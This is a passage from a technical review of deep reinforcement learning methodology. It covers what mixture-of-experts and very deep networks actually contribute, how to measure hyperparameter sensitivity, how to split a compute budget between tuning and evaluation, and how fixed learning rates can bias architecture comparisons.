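The best example of a gain that survived while its explanation changed comes from Atari. An Atari agent's convolutional layers turn the screen into a grid with a vector of features, called a token, at each position. The standard network flattens this grid into one list and feeds it to a dense layer. *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues, 2024) replaced that layer with a mixture of experts, several smaller networks whose outputs the agent combines. In the most successful version, each expert processes learned weighted averages of all the tokens.

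"Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL" tested mixture-of-experts layers with one to eight experts in DQN and Rainbow, and compared them with standard layers widened by the same factors. The tests covered 20 games, with five seeds and 200 million steps per run. In Rainbow, going from one expert to eight raised the score by about 20%, while widening the standard layer eightfold lowered it by about 40%. Eight experts also beat the baseline on a larger set of 60 games.

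Matching parameter counts shows which network uses its parameters better, but it can exaggerate the practical gain. If both networks started at 100, the one with experts would end at 120 and the widened baseline at 60, so two-thirds of the gap would come from the baseline getting worse. Someone choosing a method would compare the experts with the standard layer at its best width. The widened layer might also have done better with a different learning rate, as PPO's larger policy network might have.

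Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that experts an eighth of the size worked just as well, and credited the mixture's sparse structure. Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) then tested the mixture's parts in *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*. A single large expert performed about as well as several, so having multiple experts could not be the main cause of the gain. Adding an extra layer to the baseline did not help. But a simplified Rainbow with no experts improved when it kept the tokens separate and summed or averaged them later, instead of flattening the grid. Scrambling the positions before forming the tokens gave the worst results of any scheme they tried, which suggests that the spatial arrangement matters.

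Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced the problem to the connection between the convolutional and dense layers. Suppose the convolutional layers output an 11 × 11 grid with 32 features at each position, and the dense layer has 512 units. Flattening the grid produces 3,872 numbers, so the connection has about 1.98 million weights. Averaging each feature over all positions instead produces 32 numbers, so the connection has 16,384 weights.

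When Sokar and Castro widened only this connection, performance fell by almost as much as when they enlarged the whole network. Pruning only this connection worked better than pruning everything. Simple averaging let Rainbow benefit from greater width in tests with five seeds, and it also beat the baseline on the full set of 60 games. They report that averaging works better than the more complicated methods and needs less computation.

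Castro worked on all three papers, and all three used the Dopamine library. The revision is more credible because the group had no obvious reason to undermine its own first explanation, but the shared code makes the papers weaker as independent replications. *Stop Regressing* (2024), which Castro also co-wrote, repeated the DQN test on the same 20 games. The experts offset some of the harm from a larger network, which is a weaker result than steady improvement. Replacing the squared-error loss with a classification loss improved scores by a roughly constant factor, regardless of the number of experts.

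### What very deep networks add

The goal-reaching networks of Wang and colleagues had the largest gains of all these cases. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal. These are five of the ten tasks:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 ± 33 | 762 ± 30 |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 ± 8 | 387 ± 21 |
| Four-legged robot, U5 maze | 0.97 ± 0.7 | 61 ± 18 |
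| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 ± 1.3 | 649 ± 19 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 59 ± 21 |

The ratios can mislead when the shallow network scores close to zero. Wang and colleagues report a 1,051-fold improvement for the humanoid in the big maze, but the deep network still spends only 6% of its time near the goal. The increase in the humanoid's score from 13 to 649 without a maze is far more impressive. Each result uses five seeds, and if the ± values are standard errors, as in the paper's figures, the least certain of the ten gains is almost three standard errors in size.

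The paper also tested deeper networks in the competing methods. SAC, and versions of SAC and TD3 that relabel past experience with new goals, gained nothing from more than four layers and sometimes got worse. The deep version of the paper's own method beat all the competitors on eight of ten tasks. In two humanoid mazes, SAC learned faster at first and ended about level. Deeper networks took longer to train, however. On the humanoid task without a maze, the paper's method took 11 hours with 64 layers and 1.5 hours with four, while SAC took half an hour.

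Part of the benefit of depth comes from better data. Wang and colleagues had one network gather experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it without acting themselves. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the gathering network was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow. A deeper network therefore explores better and learns more from what it finds, and the gain depends on both.

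The gains from depth depended on other design choices. Performance fell sharply without layer normalization, and ReLU scaled much worse than Swish, a smoother activation function. Adding SimbaV2's normalization cut the training needed to reach a score of 400 by 17% with 16 layers and 25% with 32.

Follow-ups suggest other changes can replace some of the depth. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) varies depth from 2 to 16 layers on two of the tasks and trains the critic on sequences of three actions instead of single actions. At every depth, the change either helped or made no difference. In the hardest maze for the four-legged robot, two layers with action sequences did about as well as 16 without them. On the humanoid task, action sequences kept helping as the networks got deeper, so the two changes appear to complement each other there.

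*ANCRe* (2026) repeats the setup with 16 and 64 layers and the original hyperparameters. It attributes some wasted depth to the fixed shortcuts between layers and gets better results when training can rearrange them. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the deep design for a new goal-reaching method and uses the original method as its baseline. Other researchers have found the design worth building on, but its best depth depends on details that the first sweep held fixed.

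### Margins, baselines and tasks

| Case | Main sweep | Tasks and seeds | Treatment of the older network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTrXL | 25 draws of three hyperparameters | 1 maze, one run per draw | Same draws |
| BRO | 5 critic sizes × 5 replay ratios | Subset of 40 tasks, 10 seeds | Critic enlarged too |
| SimBa | 0.1 to 17 million parameters | 3 humanoid tasks | Enlarged too |
| SimbaV2 | 0.3 to 17.8 million critic parameters | 12 hard tasks | SimBa enlarged too |
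| Mixture of experts | 1 to 8 experts | 20 games, 5 seeds | Widened by the same factor |
| Very deep networks | 4 to 64 layers | 10 tasks, 5 seeds | Competing methods deepened too |

Most of these margins are much larger than seed noise. GTrXL leads the LSTM on DMLab-30 by about 17 standard errors. Based on the published intervals for all 57 tasks, SimBa leads SAC by about seven standard errors, and SimbaV2 leads SimBa by about five. SAINT's average lead over its best baseline on the traffic task was smaller, at 1.7 standard errors. The order among the newer networks is less certain. SimBa leads BRO by about two standard errors with few updates per step, but by less than half a standard error with many updates.

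GTrXL has the fairest test of hyperparameters, while the others have fairer tests of network size. Sokar and Castro used the library's default hyperparameters at every size, and Wang and colleagues list one learning rate for every depth, so some of the harm that size does to older networks may come from keeping settings that suit small ones. Testing on many tasks also does not isolate the effect of the architecture, as ACT's first place among the offline methods illustrates.

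The gains also have limits that a sweep with one learning algorithm would miss. Sokar and colleagues report that mixtures of experts did not bring similar gains to PPO or SAC. BRO and SimBa benefited from a larger critic but not from a larger actor, while the very deep networks needed both to be larger on some tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained their method offline, increasing the depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance on two of three tasks and improved it slightly on the third.

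## How can sensitivity be measured, and what does it cost?

GTrXL's sorted returns showed how each network performed under the same 25 settings, but only in one maze. With several tasks, a method can also be sensitive because it has a good configuration for each task but none that works well on all of them. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, by Jacob Adkins, Michael Bowling and Adam White, gives a formula for this kind of sensitivity. Estimating it reliably takes many training runs, and most research groups can run only a few hundred.

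### The score lost by using one configuration

Adkins and colleagues score a run by its average return over the whole of training. Averaging over seeds gives p(h, e), the performance of configuration h on task e. A good PPO configuration earned about 2,300 on HalfCheetah but only 33 on Swimmer, a task with a simulated swimming robot, so a plain average of the two would mostly reflect HalfCheetah. They therefore put every task on a common scale:

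Γ(h, e) = [p(h, e) − p₅(e)] / [p₉₅(e) − p₅(e)].

Here p₅(e) and p₉₅(e) are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results on task e, across all the algorithms and configurations in the study. The best configurations can score slightly above 1. Percentiles are more stable than the minimum and maximum, which a single outlier can change.

The sensitivity of an algorithm over a set of tasks E is then

Φ = (1/|E|) × Σ over e of max_h Γ(h, e) − max_h [(1/|E|) × Σ over e of Γ(h, e)].

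The first term is the tuned score, the average when each task gets its own best configuration. The second is the average score of the best single configuration used for all tasks.

Suppose a running task has percentiles of 200 and 2,200, a swimming task has percentiles of 0 and 40, and a researcher tests three configurations:

| Configuration | Running return | Running score | Swimming return | Swimming score | Mean score |
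|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.90 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| B | 1,600 | 0.70 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| C | 800 | 0.30 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

With per-environment tuning, the researcher uses A for running and C for swimming. The tuned score is (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85. The best single configuration is B, at 0.65, although it comes first on neither task. The sensitivity is 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20.

With only one task, the two terms are identical and the sensitivity is always zero. A grid on one traffic task, like SAINT's, therefore can't measure sensitivity in this sense. The formula also doesn't account for how many configurations work. An algorithm has zero sensitivity even if 624 of its 625 configurations fail, as long as the remaining one is the best on every task. The measure therefore suits a user who can copy that configuration from a paper, but not one who has to find it.

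### Performance against sensitivity

A change to an algorithm can raise both its tuned score and its sensitivity. To show both, Adkins and colleagues plot algorithms with sensitivity on the horizontal axis and tuned score on the vertical axis. They draw a diagonal with a slope of 1 through the reference algorithm's point and divide the plot into five regions.

The diagonal has a simple meaning. The tuned score minus the sensitivity is the score of the best single configuration, so every algorithm on the diagonal does as well as the reference with one fixed configuration. Algorithms above it do better, and those below it do worse. These invented examples take the three-configuration case as the reference and put one algorithm in each region:

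| Compared with the reference | Tuned score | Sensitivity | Best single configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Better and less sensitive | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Better, with a smaller rise in sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Better, with a larger rise in sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Slightly worse, but much less sensitive | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Worse and more sensitive | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

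The three algorithms with a tuned score of 0.90 would look equally good in a paper that reported scores tuned separately for each task, but one of them is worse than the reference for a user who can't tune.

Two algorithms can also have the same sensitivity even if one needs a single hyperparameter tuned for each task and the other needs a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the effective hyperparameter dimensionality, as the fewest hyperparameters a user must tune for each task, starting from the best single configuration, to reach 95% of the tuned score. In the example, the target is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. If tuning the learning rate alone raised the score from 0.65 to 0.78, and also tuning the clipping value raised it to 0.82, the effective dimensionality would be 2.

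A few hyperparameters often account for most of the effect. Omi and colleagues found this with their correlation measure for VQ-BeT, one of the offline algorithms they tested. The three most influential of its twelve hyperparameters accounted for a median of 74.5% of the total correlation.

### What normalization did to PPO

Adkins and colleagues applied both measures to PPO and six variants that normalize some quantity during training. They used five tasks from Brax, a simulator that runs on graphics processors: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d. The grid had five values for each of four hyperparameters:

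- the actor's learning rate;
- the critic's learning rate;
- the weight of a bonus for keeping the policy random;
- λ, which sets how far the learning targets rely on real rewards rather than estimates.

Testing five values for each of four hyperparameters gives 5⁴ = 625 configurations. With seven versions of PPO, five tasks and 200 seeds, the total is 4.375 million runs. The study took about 4.5 GPU years. Each run averaged only roughly 32 seconds because the whole training loop ran on the GPU.

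Three of the variants normalize the advantage. The standard form subtracts the mean of each small batch and divides by its standard deviation. The other two come from DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment. Both divide the advantage by the gap between high and low recent returns, and one sets a minimum for the divisor. Two more variants apply symlog, one to the critic's targets and the other to the observations. Symlog replaces x with sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), so 10 becomes 2.4 and 1,000 becomes 6.9. The last variant rescales observations with a running mean and standard deviation.

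No variant clearly raised the tuned score while lowering sensitivity. All three forms of advantage normalization raised both the tuned score and sensitivity. The score rose by more than sensitivity with the standard form, but by less with the two DreamerV3 forms, whose best single configurations therefore did worse than plain PPO's. Applying symlog to the critic's targets lowered the tuned score and may have raised sensitivity slightly. The two kinds of observation normalization may have lowered sensitivity a little, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell.

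These results contradict the common view that normalization makes PPO easier to tune. They also show how a real gain can depend on extra tuning. Whether plain PPO or one of the DreamerV3 variants scored higher depended on how many hyperparameters Adkins and colleagues tuned for each task, and that variant needed more of them tuned than plain PPO to reach 95% of its tuned score.

Adkins and colleagues list one configuration for each variant and task, apparently the best. With these configurations, standard advantage normalization raised the return by 23% on Swimmer and 8% on Walker2d, made little difference on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and lowered it by 5% on Ant. The gain therefore comes mainly from Swimmer and Walker2d. Still, when they left out one task at a time, the variants mostly stayed in the same regions of the plane.

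Plain PPO's listed configuration for Hopper is at the edge of the grid for three of the four hyperparameters, so better values may lie outside the grid. Adkins and colleagues excluded any configuration that diverged in more than 10% of its runs, and averaged each remaining configuration's score over only the runs that did not diverge. A configuration could therefore diverge in up to 10% of its runs without lowering its score.

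They also note that the result depends on which tasks are chosen, how the grid is spaced and how scores are normalized. Someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy tasks that every configuration solves, although score normalization partly prevents this.

These variants all change the learning algorithm more than the architecture. Every version used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. The closest to an architectural change is running observation normalization, which is also one of SimBa's three components. The experiment therefore doesn't show that better architectures are harder to tune, but the same two measures would work for comparing networks.

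Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable sweep that included an architecture, in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They tested six alternatives to SAC's usual critic on 14 tasks, with about 27,000 runs spread over randomly chosen configurations. One alternative was a dueling network, which had done well in Korkmaz's low-data Atari tests. In SAC, learning advantages improved neither return nor robustness to hyperparameters, whether it was done with the dueling network or with a separate training objective. The gains came from changing the learning targets. The test somewhat favours the standard critic, because Kleuker and colleagues centred the range of configurations on one they had tuned for ordinary SAC and gave the dueling version a single critic where SAC has two.

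### Ranking algorithms by one configuration

Reporting only the best single configuration is simpler than measuring sensitivity, and it needs fewer runs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a procedure with four steps:

1. Run every configuration on every task with a few seeds, such as three.
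2. Convert each result to the share of all results on that task that it beats. A run that beats 75 of 100 results scores 0.75.
3. Choose the configuration with the highest average score across the tasks.
4. Run only that configuration again on every task, with many more seeds.

The average in the third step corresponds to the second term of the sensitivity formula, with a different normalization.

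To see how often the usual practice ranks algorithms incorrectly, Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 seeds for every configuration. Two of the algorithms were versions of DQN, and the other two were simpler methods without neural networks. The full data gave a reliable ranking of the algorithms on each task. The team then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing fewer runs from the data and tuning each algorithm separately on each task. The table shows how often a simulated paper got the ranking wrong.

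| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With three runs, about half of the simulated papers on Acrobot and Cliff World still got the order of the four algorithms wrong. That is far better than random guessing, which would be wrong 96% of the time because four algorithms have 24 possible orders. The number of runs needed varies widely between tasks. Ten were enough on Cartpole, but Acrobot still had an error rate of 22% after 30.

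Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) also simulated the four-step procedure 10,000 times in the journal version, *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*. They used three runs to choose each configuration and 250 to evaluate it, and every simulation ranked the four algorithms in the correct overall order. The whole procedure takes 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 for separate tuning with ten runs per configuration. Choosing configurations takes only 662 of the 1,762 hours, and the final comparison takes the other 1,100.

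This perfect record is for one ranking averaged over six tasks, which is easier to get right than the individual tasks on which the table counts errors. Rankings on single tasks remained less consistent even under the new procedure.

The procedure can also reveal failures that go unnoticed when each task is tuned separately. One version of DQN looked reliable on all six tasks when each had its own configuration, but with a single configuration for all six, it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

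Patterson and colleagues also used the procedure to settle a dispute about DDPG. The original version adds noise to the agent's actions, with each noise value correlated with the one before it, but later researchers often used independent noise. Patterson's group tried 36 configurations on 28 robot-control tasks with three runs each, then ran the best one 30 times per task. They found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of noise.

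### Configurations that suit only their tuning seeds

The fourth step uses new runs because a configuration can win the search by luck. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured this effect in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* by testing chosen configurations on ten seeds that the search had not used. The table gives results for PPO on Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum and lower scores are better. Under the task's usual rules, a run that never succeeds scores 500. DEHB is an automated search that gives many configurations a short trial and continues with the promising ones.

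| Tuning seeds | Random search, tuning | Random search, new seeds | DEHB, tuning | DEHB, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 136.8 | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| 3 | 88.2 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 381.1 |
| 5 | 89.2 | 116.8 | 79.3 | 465.1 |
| 10 | 108.3 | 100.1 | 156.0 | 464.8 |

Luck can explain the first row. Suppose a configuration scores about 71 on 37% of seeds and 500 on the rest. Its true average is about 341, but it looks excellent in 63% of one-seed tests. A search that tries many such configurations will almost certainly find one that looks excellent. For random search, the gap mostly closed with more tuning seeds.

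Luck can't explain DEHB's result with five tuning seeds. A configuration that averages 465 on new seeds could succeed on only about 8% of them, so its chance of succeeding on all five tuning seeds would be about one in 250,000. Something other than the seeds probably differed between DEHB's tuning runs and the final tests. Random search therefore gives the better estimate of how much a lucky seed can mislead.

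Eimer and colleagues warn that comparing a new method's results on its tuning seeds with baseline results on new seeds is unfair. They recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, and the same search budget and search space for every method. They also advise tuning as many hyperparameters as possible, because nearly all mattered. The worst value of a hyperparameter performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases.

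A wide search can be done with few runs. The developers of the IDAAC method had used 810 runs to tune it by hand on three Procgen games. The configurations DEHB found with a budget of either 16 or 64 runs ranked slightly better on average. Because the comparison covers only three games, it is better evidence that a search with few runs can match hand tuning than that it can beat it.

*The Cell Must Go On* (2025) gives another example of unreliable selection. It tested agents on small games based on Agar.io, in which a cell grows by eating pellets. The researchers ran thousands of GPU jobs to tune each algorithm for each game, but had enough compute for only three seeds per configuration. SAC sometimes did better on a game with settings tuned for another game than with settings tuned for that one. Either the search had missed the best settings for those games, or the difference arose by chance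 in the final test. The researchers consider three seeds too few.

### Testing on fewer tasks

Using fewer tasks also saves runs, but choosing those tasks at random can lead to the wrong ranking of algorithms. When Patterson and colleagues chose configurations on two random tasks out of six, with three runs each, only about 40% of the simulated experiments ranked the four algorithms correctly. Even with four tasks and 100 runs per configuration, they could not reliably separate the two simplest algorithms.

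Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024; journal version February 2026) selected tasks more carefully for *ARLBench*, a benchmark for comparing automated methods of tuning PPO, DQN and SAC. They first ran 256 configurations of each algorithm with ten seeds on every suitable task, more than 100,000 runs in all. They then tested how well the configurations' ranks on each small subset of tasks predicted their average ranks across all the tasks, and kept the subset with the highest correlation.

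Part of that correlation is automatic, because the selected tasks also count towards the average. If all tasks were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between k selected tasks and all n would be about √(k/n). The last column gives this value.

| Algorithm | Tasks selected | Correlation with the full set | Correlation if tasks were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 of 21 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
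| DQN | 5 of 13 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| SAC | 4 of 8 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The selected tasks do much better than this minimum, so they are informative about the other tasks. The correlations are still somewhat overstated because PPO's five tasks are the best of 20,349 possible sets. Becktepe and colleagues also ran four tuning methods on the small and full sets and found similar rankings, although many of the differences between methods were within the margin of error.

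Evaluating one tuning method on all the selected tasks takes 937 GPU hours, while the full task sets would take 8,163 hours with Stable Baselines3. Most of this saving comes from faster code, which would run the full sets 3.6 times as fast, in about 2,280 hours. Using the smaller sets makes the evaluation another 2.4 times as fast, saving about 1,340 hours each time. The study behind the selection used 32,588 GPU hours, which the smaller sets would save over about 24 evaluations.

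Becktepe and colleagues chose their tasks after running everything on all of them, so their result is consistent with the failure of random subsets. For the same reason, a researcher can't assume the selected tasks suit a new architecture. Results on those tasks predict how configurations of three existing algorithms rank, but a transformer with memory, for example, might differ from those algorithms mainly on tasks outside the selection.

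Becktepe and colleagues also found that performance can change abruptly as a hyperparameter changes, whereas Eimer and colleagues had found mostly smooth changes. For DQN on CartPole, for example, configurations with high returns lie right next to ones that nearly fail. In such cases, a grid with three values per hyperparameter could easily miss the good configurations or the bad ones.

### Dividing 600 runs

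Suppose a researcher has enough compute for 600 runs, split equally between a new architecture and a baseline. The researcher could first test twelve configurations of each on five tasks with three seeds, which takes 2 × 12 × 5 × 3 = 360 runs, and pick the configuration of each architecture with the highest average score. The other 240 runs would compare the two winners on new seeds, with 24 runs for each architecture on each task.

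If normalized scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds, each configuration's average over 15 selection runs has a standard error of 0.2/√15, or 0.052. Even if all twelve configurations were equally good, the winner would still appear to beat the average by 1.63 × 0.052, or about 0.08. The new runs remove this false lead. In the final comparison, each architecture's score is averaged over 120 runs, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/120), or 0.026.

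The researcher could also test more configurations with fewer seeds, or use more tasks. The table compares three plans, assuming that the configurations are random draws whose true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the new architecture's true lead varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.15.

| | 12 configurations, 5 tasks, 3 seeds | 36 configurations, 5 tasks, 1 seed | 12 configurations, 10 tasks, 1 seed |
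|---|---|---|---|
| Runs for selection | 360 | 360 | 240 |
| Runs for the final comparison | 240 | 240 | 360 |
| New seeds per architecture and task | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Expected true advantage of the chosen configuration over an average one | 0.145 | 0.158 | 0.138 |
| Standard error of the lead on the tested tasks | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Standard error of the lead on similar tasks in general | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.052 |

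Searching 36 configurations with one seed each finds a slightly better configuration than searching 12 with three seeds each, even though each measurement is noisier. Thirty-six is also within the 25 to 50 trials that Omi and colleagues recommend. The advantage depends on configurations differing a lot. If the standard deviation across configurations were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the three-seed plan would do slightly better (0.057 versus 0.052).

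Using ten tasks makes selection only slightly worse and makes the final result much more informative about other tasks. With five tasks, nearly all the uncertainty about results on similar tasks comes from the choice of tasks, so extra seeds would hardly reduce it.

Any of these plans can repeat some configurations more often than others. In *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026) point out that the configuration can affect both the average return and how much returns vary. Their search method adjusts the number of repeats for each configuration as it runs.

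Measuring sensitivity takes more of the budget. In the first plan, each configuration has only three runs per task. If all twelve configurations were equally good, luck would raise the tuned score by about 0.19 and the best single configuration's average by about 0.08. The researcher would therefore report a sensitivity of about 0.10 for an architecture that has none. With 200 seeds, as in the PPO experiment, the same error for twelve configurations would be about 0.01.

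The remedy is again to use new runs. The researcher could use the last 240 runs to test both the best single configuration and each task's own best, with 12 seeds for each. The standard error of each architecture's sensitivity would then be about 0.037, and the estimate would tend to be low, because three runs are often too few to identify a task's true best configuration. The standard error of the comparison between the two architectures would also rise, from 0.026 to 0.037.

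## What can a robustness claim across a grid establish, and what can it not?

The claim that a new architecture is "robust across configurations" in a sweep can mean four different things, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim about the new architecture | What to compare | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It wins at every configuration | New and baseline, one configuration at a time | A clear lead in every comparison |
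| It wins on average | The two averages over the sweep | A stated range, with both architectures run over all of it |
| It wins when both sides are tuned | The best configuration of each | Equal search budgets, then new seeds for both winners |
| It varies little | Its own configurations with one another | A stated margin, and enough seeds to rule out larger differences |

Winning at every configuration is hard to prove. If twelve independent comparisons each have an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, all twelve will detect one only 7% of the time. A higher mean in all twelve, as in the SAINT grid, is much easier to get than a clear lead in all twelve.

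An average win is easier to establish, but it can come from a few configurations where the baseline fails. If the new architecture leads by 60 points at two such configurations and trails by 5 at the other ten, it still leads by about 6 on average. Low variation across the grid involves no comparison with the baseline, and even an architecture that scores zero at every configuration has it.

If both architectures are tested on the same grid and the new one does better at every configuration, it also does better after tuning within that grid, because it beats the baseline even at the baseline's best configuration. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) comes close to this design. It proposes a learning algorithm that accounts for how surprising an action was as well as its advantage, and reports lower error than an ordinary policy-gradient method at every learning rate, batch size and width tested.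 Readers can therefore compare the two methods at their separate best learning rates, which a grid over blocks and heads alone doesn't allow.

### How a fixed learning rate can pick the winner

The returns in this table are invented. They are true means, so seed noise plays no part.

| Blocks | New, rate 0.0001 | New, 0.0003 | New, 0.001 | Baseline, 0.0001 | Baseline, 0.0003 | Baseline, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
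| 1 | 60 | 74 | 80 | 70 | 82 | 76 |
| 3 | 64 | 78 | 84 | 78 | 88 | 72 |
| 5 | 66 | 80 | 82 | 86 | 84 | 60 |

Suppose the researchers develop the new architecture first, find that a learning rate of 0.001 suits it, and then use 0.001 for both networks to be fair. The new architecture wins by 4 points with one block, 12 with three and 22 with five. They would naturally report that the gain is robust to depth and grows with it. But if each network gets its own best learning rate at each depth, the baseline wins by 2, 4 and 4 points.

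The fixed learning rate creates two more false impressions. The baseline appears to get worse with depth, falling from 76 to 60, although with tuning it improves from 82 to 86. The new architecture appears insensitive to its settings because its three scores at 0.001 differ by only 4 points, but changing the learning rate can lower its score by 20. Running more seeds would not correct any of these false impressions.

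Researchers usually vary one part and fix everything else so that any difference must come from that part, as *RN-D* argues for its actor's width. That reasoning is sound for the chosen learning rate. But if the best rate depends on width, the comparison also measures how well the chosen rate suits each width.

In real networks too, which optimizer does better can depend on the learning rate. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) compared two optimizers, Adam and SGD with momentum (stochastic gradient descent that carries part of each update over into the next), on an image-recognition task. SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam did better below about 0.001. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between them. Bell and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimizer may hardly matter with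 a suitable learning rate.

### Why the best learning rate moves

Part of the cause is that one Adam update can change the output of a wide layer more than that of a narrow one. A unit in a layer of width d sums d weighted inputs, and Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If those changes all push the unit's output the same way, the output moves by about η × d times the size of a typical input. Widening the layer from 64 to 256 units therefore quadruples the effect of one update, and the learning rate has to fall to about a quarter to compensate. Depth can have a similar effect, because each block adds its output to the signal and one update changes all the blocks.

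Maximal update parameterization (μP) corrects for width by dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by d and adjusting their starting weights. Without it, researchers have to retune the rate at every width, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that μP works for simple linear networks of any depth.

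The evidence on depth is more mixed:

- In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate halved from 0.016 to 0.008 as language models grew from 8 to 24 layers, with width growing in proportion. A correction for depth kept it between 0.014 and 0.016. The best loss at each depth was about the same with or without the correction, so the deeper models were not worse, only harder to tune with a borrowed rate.
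- *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) describes a similar drift for many leading optimizers, and removes it by shrinking each block's contribution in inverse proportion to depth.
- In *DistP* (2026), the best rate for standard networks shifted with width but stayed roughly the same over the depths tested. The paper expects that to fail in deeper networks.

Longer training may also make the exact learning rate less important. In the experiments in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, the range of nearly optimal learning rates widened with more training steps, until a rate of the right order of magnitude was probably good enough.

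Most of this research concerns supervised learning, but the same problem appears in work closer to reinforcement learning. Soibelman et al. (2025), in *CayleyPy RL*, trained networks to guide a search for paths between arrangements of 16 items. In the supervised part of the project, wider networks could do better when given a lower learning rate and more training. *LpWM* (2026), which studies networks that predict how an environment will change, adopts μP because differences between widths might otherwise reflect the optimization rather than what the networks had learned. Even with μP, the best learning rate did not always carry over.

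Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained A2C agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. At each of seven computing budgets, they tried seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four network sizes. The best learning rate changed little with the budget. By their final fitted formulas, a thousandfold increase in computation lowers it by only about 15% in Starpilot and 43% in Craftax.

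However, the best batch size rises about 15-fold in Starpilot and 6-fold in Craftax over the same increase. Larger batches usually allow higher learning rates, so someone who kept the batch size fixed might need a much lower rate. Zheng and colleagues also used layer normalization throughout and increased training along with network size, so their result does not isolate the effect of width. It does show that the drift seen in supervised learning can't be assumed for every reinforcement-learning agent.

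Few groups can tune every hyperparameter. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* varies the width, batch size and number of updates per step, but keeps its other hyperparameters at recommended values. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) recommends a compromise in which all algorithms share general settings such as width on each task, but researchers still sweep the learning rate. Sweeping the learning rate instead of the head count would also improve a block-by-head grid without adding configurations, since three depths with four learning rates make twelve, as do three depths with four head counts. Running the baseline through the same grid would expose a reversal like the one in the invented example.

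Training choices other than the learning rate also interact with architecture. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) crossed six critic architectures with several training methods, at several critic sizes. Neither a better architecture nor a better training method was enough by itself to make large critics work well.

### The range and spacing of the grid

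Including the learning rate in the grid helps only if the grid contains good values for both methods. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) gives an example with two kinds of momentum, Nesterov and heavy ball, used to train a small language model. The experimenters ran each search ten times. Nesterov came out ahead when the grid had nine learning rates (1, 5, 10 and so on up to 40), but heavy ball came out ahead when it had only four of those rates (10, 20, 30 and 40).

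Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, found that the choice of which hyperparameters to search can matter just as much. On the image task that Bell and colleagues later studied, SGD beat Adam when Cooper's team tuned only the learning rate. When they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam's formula, the two optimizers performed about equally well.

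Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients plus ε. If ε is much larger than the gradients, the divisor is almost constant and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. A search that includes such values is therefore unlikely to find Adam much worse than SGD with momentum. Bell and colleagues found no meaningful effect of ε, but they tested values only up to 0.0001, which may be too low for Adam to behave this way.

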